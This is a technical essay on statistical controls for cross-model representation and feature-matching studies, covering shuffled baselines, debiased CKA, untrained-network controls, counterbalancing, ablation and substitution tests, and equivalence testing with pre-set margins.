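Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would have a CKA score of about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. Real neurons correlate with one another, which usually makes this inflation smaller. Debiased CKA removes the contribution of the similarity matrices' diagonals and adjusts the centring, so unrelated data score about zero on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

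Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures, using functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and MEG, which measures magnetic fields around the head. With ordinary, biased CKA, the MEG data scored as high when shuffled as when correctly matched, and the MRI data scored only slightly higher when matched. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the matched data, it showed a small positive similarity with MRI and none with MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have reported that both networks resembled the MEG recordings, although the score didn't depend on which picture the person had seen.

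Gröger and colleagues found that this bias can create an apparent trend across models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, even if some process images and others text. But larger models also tend to have wider layers and more of them, which raises CKA by chance. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with text. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size.

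An index based on nearest neighbours was almost unaffected, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The index is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 10/1,023, or 1%, for unrelated models of any width. At least some of the similarity between models is therefore real, but the evidence for it is stronger for local neighbourhoods than for the overall geometry that CKA measures.

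### What a score of zero means

A measure should return zero on shuffled data only if zero means no similarity. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, ran shuffled controls for eight measures on three image networks, and five didn't return zero. Zero would have been wrong for four of those five, because they are zero when two sets of values are identical: Procrustes distance, soft-matching distance (which pairs up neurons), the angle whose cosine is CKA, and a distance between the networks' outputs. The angle was about 1.57 radians, a right angle, which is the correct result for no similarity.

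The exception was Bures similarity, another comparison of the networks' tables of dot products. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.264–0.294 on shuffled pairs, while debiased CKA scored at most 0.00054. Armenta's Bures scores for different trained networks were 0.478–0.595. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from the measure itself, and he does not treat these scores as evidence of shared structure. The shuffled and main scores are only roughly comparable because the controls used 2,048 images and the main analysis used 25,000. He also reports no p-values for the controls.

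### Matched SAE features in groups

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matched SAE latents have the same relations to one another in two models. For example, the decoder directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might be close together in both. The researchers paired latents by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text, then compared the decoder directions using SVCCA, a form of CCA that first discards low-variance directions.

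They grouped the pairs by meaning and ran two controls. The first shuffled the pairings within each group, and the second compared random sets of latents of the same size. Every group scored higher than the random sets. The table shows the average scores for the within-group shuffles, using one pair of layers from two Pythia models and one from two Gemma models.

| Group | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
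|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Eleven of the twelve results had p-values of 0.01 or less. The exception was countries in the Gemma models, with p = 0.07 and only 21 pairs. Shuffled scores are generally higher for small groups because CCA can fit a few points more easily, so a matched score of 0.39 is weaker evidence with 21 pairs than it would be with 200. The paper reports several p-values as 0.00, but with 1,000 shuffles the smallest value the formula above can produce is 1/1,001.

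These results are good evidence that the matching captures relations between individual latents as well as their general topic, but they apply to a selected set of pairs. The researchers dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents shared a partner. In the comparisons of whole layers, this typically left about 20% of the pairs, and they note that filtering raised the scores. The shuffles used only the remaining pairs, so the null distribution doesn't account for the matching or the filtering. The researchers reduced the circularity by using activations to choose the pairs and decoder directions to score them.

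For a larger pair of models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the best score was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Lan and colleagues ran only ten shuffles for these models, so the p-value can't be below 1/11, or about 0.09. The size of the gap is more convincing than any p-value from so few shuffles. None of these experiments involved intervening on a latent, so they don't show that matched latents have the same effects.

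### Scrambling the source and the map separately

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, shuffled two parts of a causal experiment separately. They tried to predict a larger language model's circuit, the set of components most important for a task, from importance scores in a smaller model. They multiplied the smaller model's scores by a table of weights to score each component of the larger model. They trained the weights so that keeping the high-scoring components would preserve the larger model's normal output.

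To test a predicted circuit, the researchers kept different proportions of the larger model's components, highest-scoring first, and measured how much of its performance remained. The table shows the average over these proportions for Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the weights for each task on the other five tasks.

| Task | Normal method | Source scores scrambled | Map's outputs scrambled | Untrained map |
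|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task (Mary and John) | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Addition | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easier set | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, harder set | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Scrambling the map's outputs, which assigns its predictions to the wrong components of the larger model, removed most of the benefit on nearly every task. Scrambling the source scores, which assigns the same values to the wrong components of the smaller model, removed the whole benefit on subtraction. On the easier science questions, however, it lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.40, so about two thirds of the improvement over an untrained map didn't depend on which source components were important. The map had probably learned which components of the larger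 model are useful for many tasks.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the method depends on both the source signal and the learned correspondence. The results support this for multiple choice and arithmetic, but much less for the easier science questions. A stricter control would also retrain the map with scrambled scores, using a different scramble for each task, because a map can learn to undo a fixed scramble. The paper gives only one score for each control on each task, with no null distribution, so it's hard to judge small differences such as 0.31 against 0.28.

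### Untrained networks

A shuffle removes everything that matched inputs have in common, including similarities that exist before a network learns anything. For example, long sentences produce longer activation sequences than short ones, and two dark photographs have similar pixels. A network with random weights preserves some of these similarities. In an untrained-network control, the researcher replaces one network with a randomly weighted copy, keeps the inputs correctly matched, and repeats the analysis, including refitting any map or SAE.

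Distance correlation measures whether inputs that are far apart in one representation are also far apart in the other. In Armenta's results, it was at most 0.024 on shuffled pairs and 0.13–0.30 between trained networks and untrained copies. Both controls are useful because a score of 0.25 would be far above the shuffled scores but still within the range for untrained copies.

*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) reports a similar ordering for a model that aligns different people's brain recordings with the help of an image network. Matches based on the aligned recordings were correct 46.2% of the time with a trained image network, 6.6% with an untrained one, and 1.0% after retraining the model on shuffled pairs. Most of the alignment therefore depends on what the image network learned.

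In a substitution experiment, only the source can be untrained, because an untrained target has no behaviour to restore. If a mapped random source works nearly as well as the trained one, most of the effect comes from the map or the input. A low score for the random source is weaker evidence, because random weights can also produce activations too uniform for any method to use.

### Confounds that travel with the correct pairs

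A similarity score above the shuffled baseline can't show which shared property, such as meaning or syntax, makes the correct pairs match. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) pairs sentences either with paraphrases or with sentences that have the same syntax, and shuffling the pairs reduces the measured similarity to about zero in both cases.

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) shuffles increasing proportions of image and text pairs, and the similarity between the two falls steadily. Its comparison also includes untrained networks and raw pixel values. The paper notes that images in one category often have similar pixels, such as the green landscape behind animals, so matching by colour can look like matching by meaning.

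The same can happen with the earlier pair of features, one for sentence length and one for negation, if the test sentences are distributed like this:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 90 | 10 |
| Without a negation | 10 | 90 |

The features will correlate at 0.8. Shuffling the sentences brings the correlation close to zero, so the false match easily passes the permutation test, and more shuffles only make the p-value smaller.

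The researcher can remove the coincidence by counterbalancing, which means writing or selecting 50 sentences for each of the four combinations of length and negation. Length then no longer predicts negation, and the correlation falls to zero. The researcher can use the same sentences for the ablations and substitutions, with donor and base differing in negation but not in length. For translations, the researcher might also balance names, numbers, punctuation and topic, because these can remain almost unchanged between languages.

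If researchers can't balance the inputs, they can restrict the shuffle instead. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* swaps words only with others of the same length, so any agreement due to length remains in the null distribution. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed using regression instead, to remove the effects of similarity between the inputs themselves.

Controls that isolate one kind of information seem to be uncommon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined experiments on tabular data that altered or removed information about meaning. Of 18 claims that this information improved predictions, only one had a control that removed it and kept everything else the same. Eleven had no such control, and for six the published description was too vague to tell. The paper covers only nine studies and doesn't conclude that the claims are false.

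Counterbalancing works only for properties the researcher has thought of, and each two-valued property doubles the number of combinations, so ten properties would need 1,024. Some combinations may also sound unnatural, and features can behave differently on text unlike the model's training data, so it helps to repeat the test on ordinary sentences, analysing long and short ones separately.

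## Reading the tests together in a worked example

In the example of length and negation, a false match passed a permutation test because the two properties nearly always occurred together. The constructed example below applies every test to three features. One corresponds to the target, one has the same problem as that false match, and one has a different problem.

### Two networks and three candidates

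Each input has a grammatical number *n*, which is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a format *m*, which is +1 for a list and −1 for ordinary text. Both values of each variable are equally common, and *n* and *m* agree in 90% of the sample, perhaps because lists usually name several things.

Networks A and B both output 2n. In B, the target feature is t = n, and the output is 2t. Network A contains three candidate sources:

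- The format tracker has s = m, and A does not use it.
- The idle copy has s = n, and A does not use it either.
- The working feature has s = n, and A's output is 2s.

| Test | Format tracker | Idle copy | Working feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with *t* | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA with *t* | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of B's output before and after target ablation | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 0 |
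| Size of the change in A's output under source ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Substitution gives B's output the sign of the donor's *n*, all donors | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, only donors whose *n* and *m* disagree | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, all donors, map fitted on shuffled pairs | 50% on average | 50% on average | 50% on average |

All the features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so their correlation is the average of s × t. For the format tracker, this product is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The CKA is the square of the correlation, 0.64. The best linear map has a slope equal to the correlation, so it predicts 0.8*m* from the format tracker and exactly *n* from the other two.

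Target ablation sets *t* to 0, and B's output becomes 0. The result is the same in all three columns because this test does not involve network A.

Under source ablation, A's output doesn't change for the first two candidates. For the working feature, it goes from 2n to 0, a change of −2n. Half of these changes are +2 and half are −2, so a researcher who averaged them would get zero and conclude that the working feature does nothing. Multiplying each change by n avoids this because it gives −2 on every input, which is the support the correct answer loses. Effects of different latents can also cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of their shared latents, the number of flipped answers peaked at about 96 latents and then fell, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way.

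In the substitution test, B's output is twice the mapped value. For the format tracker this is 1.6*m*, which has the same sign as the donor's *n* exactly when *m* and *n* agree. The recovery score is stricter than counting correct signs. If the measure is B's output multiplied by the donor's *n*, the ceiling is 2, the floor is 0, and the format tracker averages 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, a score of 0.64. On donors where *m* and *n* disagree, it scores −0.8.

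Shuffling the fitting pairs leaves the map with a slope near zero, typically about 0.03 in either direction with 1,000 pairs, so the size of B's output drops from 2 to about 0.06. The output's sign is a less reliable measure. If one shuffle gives a slightly positive slope, the idle copy and the working feature still produce the right sign every time, and if the slope is slightly negative, they never do. Sign accuracy is 50% only when averaged over many shuffles, so a single shuffle scored by sign alone could give a worthless map a perfect score.

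### Which tests reject the false matches

The idle copy passes every test except source ablation. The within-network swaps that Grant uses would also show that the copy is idle. More donors or a better map would not, because the copy holds exactly the information B needs.

The format tracker fails on donors whose number and format disagree, but a random sample of 200 donors would contain only about 20 of these, so its overall rate of 90% could easily be mistaken for a good result with a little noise. Shuffling doesn't reveal this failure either, because the correct pairs give a slope of 0.8, far above any shuffled slope. With 999 shuffles, the format tracker gets a p-value of 0.001, the same as the working feature.

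Shuffling only among inputs with the same format separates the format tracker from the other two candidates. The format tracker's correlation stays at exactly 0.8, because each new partner has the same *m* as the old one. The other two candidates' correlations fall from 1 to 0.64. Counterbalancing number and format would make the format tracker's correlation zero from the start.

Source ablation rules out the format tracker here only because A does not use format. If A also used *m* to set the layout of its answer, ablating the tracker would have a clear effect, and the researcher would need to check which output changed.

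### Idle copies and working features in practice

The appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes an even simpler example of an idle copy, in a hand-built network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden neuron holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds the whole sum. The output depends only on the third neuron, so a probe can decode *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly from the first two neurons even though neither affects the output.

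Trained networks contain something similar. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. In the final layers, a linear probe on the activation of a patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. Replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. At the very end of the network, the replacement cannot change the answer, because the classifier reads a separate summary token that the patches can no longer affect.

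In the middle layers, by contrast, the probe did much worse on the same kind of patch, yet copying one patch's activation could change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A researcher who shortlisted features by decoding accuracy alone would have missed these activations. The probes were linear and trained on only 750 images, so the activations may hold more precise information about the count than the probes could find.

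In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT, an early transformer language model, uses grammatical number. They reasoned that removing an encoding the model uses should make it worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for this task, but uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs. A claim that another model's feature matches "BERT's number feature" would therefore have to specify whether it means the noun encoding or the verb encoding.

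### From results to claims

The table lists common patterns of results and the strongest claim each supports. "Negligible" means smaller than a margin the researcher set beforehand, as explained below. Each claim applies only to the inputs, output measure and type of ablation used in the experiment.

| Results | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|
| Correct pairs score well above shuffled pairs, with no interventions | The source predicts the target on inputs like these. |
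| Target ablation has a negligible effect | B does not measurably rely on the target for this output. |
| Target ablation matters and substitution works, but source ablation has a negligible effect | A contains information that can replace the target in B, but A does not measurably rely on it. |
| Substitution works on most donors but fails when a second property disagrees | The source carries something that usually accompanies the target property. |
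| Both ablations have matching effects, but substitution fails although B's own donor value works | The features have similar effects, but this map does not make one a substitute for the other. |
| Substitution works from A to B but not from B to A | The source can replace the target, but the reverse has not been shown. |
| Ablation weakens the correct answer but seldom changes it | The feature contributes to the behaviour. |
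| Steering changes the output, but ablation has a negligible effect | The feature can influence the output, but the network does not measurably rely on its normal value. |
| The effects match, and substitution works in both directions, including on donors that separate rival properties | The two features correspond causally. |
| The uncertainty includes both negligible and important effects | The experiment does not settle the question. |

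The row for a feature that contributes fits the name latents in Munigety's study.

Ablating a feature can have no effect because later layers don't use it or because it was already zero. The second happened in Bal's toy network, where some latents never fired for their matched feature. Bal therefore reports how often each latent fires on the relevant inputs alongside its ablation result. For five pairs of opposite features, steering a latent that never fired for its matched feature still moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others, so a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can still be used to control it.

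If ablating the source has a negligible effect, the network may still hold the same information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against treating the removal of one direction as a test of necessity. In its experiments on whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, removing a single direction accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. On nested brackets, some early layers of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, required removing more directions. Fitting a new probe after the ablation shows whether the information is still there. Self-repair can also hide an effect, so "does not measurably rely on" is safer than "does not use".

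Suppose the source feature holds a count from 0 to 3, each equally common, and the target feature holds only whether that count is odd or even. A map from source to target can be perfect, but a map from target to source can be right only half the time, because two counts fit each target value. The source can therefore replace the target but not the reverse, so the two features are not the same variable.

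*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) required success in both directions from the outset. It tested whether the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents an operation such as "next item" or "previous item" in the same way for numbers and letters. Shan recorded how the model's activation for the number 3 differed between a request for the previous item and a request for the next one. He added this difference while the model processed a request for the letter after "i", and checked whether the answer moved from "j" towards "h". He compared the effect with those of adding the difference for a wrong operation and adding each of 32 random vectors of the same length.

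Shan fixed 36 candidate transfers and the rules for success before the main experiment. A candidate had to pass on four measures, in each direction and in both combined, so its p-value was the largest of twelve. Five candidates passed on the first data set and three on the second, but only the transfer between numbers and letters just described passed on both. Its p-value after correction for all 36 candidates was 0.007. Fewer candidates passed on the second data set partly because only six met an accuracy requirement, compared with twelve on the first. A rerun with different intervention software reproduced the numbers exactly, which is good evidence that the code was correct but not that the result holds in other models. Shan limits the claim to one candidate, one prompt wording and one model.

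### Why a non-significant effect is not a zero effect

The zeros in the constructed example are exact, but real ablations almost always change the output a little, and the average change depends on which inputs the researcher chose. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data do not clearly rule out an average effect of zero, and the same data may not rule out a large effect either.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and called the treatments equally effective. But their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, included a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

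The injection experiment by Cárdenas Piepereit has the same problem. Neither pair with Mistral as the target succeeded in any of its 30 trials. If the trials were independent, success rates up to about 10% would be compatible with that result at the 95% level. But if the three trials for each question always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only ten trials, and rates up to about 26% would be compatible, including the 23.3% he observed for the one pair that passed.

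Equivalence testing deals with this by checking whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin δ and treats effects between −δ and +δ as negligible. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect could be δ or more, and the other whether it could be −δ or less. If the tests reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

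In the constructed example, ablating the working feature costs the correct answer 2 units of support. A researcher might decide that a source with less than a tenth of that effect is not doing the same job, which gives a margin of 0.2. With noisier networks, the results for four sources might be:

| Average loss of support | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Negligible |
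| 0.05 | −0.40 to 0.50 | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Above zero, but negligible |
| 1.90 | 1.70 to 2.10 | Large enough to matter |

The first two sources have the same estimated effect, and neither effect is significant, but only the first result supports calling the source idle. If the loss varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, an experiment with 25 inputs could never show that a source is idle, because its interval would extend about 0.3 either side of the estimate. With 100 inputs the interval would extend about 0.16 either side, so the estimate would still have to be close to zero. The researcher should also report the spread of effects across inputs, because the test concerns the average and large effects in opposite directions could cancel.

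### Setting the margin in advance

The choice of margin can determine whether two designs count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they send each token to specialised sub-networks. Of ten pairs of designs, five counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. The paper also includes a clearly better design to show that the test can detect a difference. The interval for that design's difference in loss ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so it would also have counted as equivalent under the widest margin in the paper, 0.05.

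Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin before the experiment, based on the smallest effect of interest. Tomek and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If earlier work suggests that acidity would have to change by 0.3 pH units to cause that loss, a margin of 0.1 is reasonable for testing whether acidity is the cause. For a correspondence claim, the effect of ablating the target can serve as a similar reference, as long as both networks share an output measure.

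A margin chosen after the results are known is much less convincing, because the researcher can pick one just wide enough to include them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in language models that use software tools, adopted a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its main results were in. All five comparisons fell inside the margin, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory because the margin was chosen late. It did use 98% intervals instead of 90% ones, to account for making five claims at once.

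When a study set no margin, readers can compare its interval with a margin they choose themselves. In the Pythia experiment by Zhang and Xin, adding a little of the mapped state changed the rate of correct outputs by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 1.26. This rules out a change of 2 points but not a gain of 1 point, which would be noticeable because the unmodified model was right only 8.8% of the time. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats three runs on the same 396 questions as 1,188 independent comparisons.

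*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest equivalence margin its data would support and leaves readers to judge whether that margin is small enough. For a positive estimate, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. With over 11,000 paired trials, even trivial effects can be statistically significant, so a conventional test would be little help in judging whether they matter.

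Some tests called equivalence tests take equivalence as the null hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, a circuit passes unless the data show that it does worse than the full model. A small experiment makes such a test easier to pass, but makes a test with a margin harder to pass. Even so, none of the circuits from naturally trained models passed, which is evidence that they were not equivalent to the full models.

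Confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty from anything the researcher didn't vary. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) repeated a substitution experiment within one model, using four random assignments of donors to base inputs. Between 15 and 23 of the 42 components had significant effects under each assignment, but only 14 did under all four. Most of the unstable ones were single attention heads with tiny effects. A feature whose verdict changes with the assignment belongs in the last row of the table of claims, however low its p-value in any one run.
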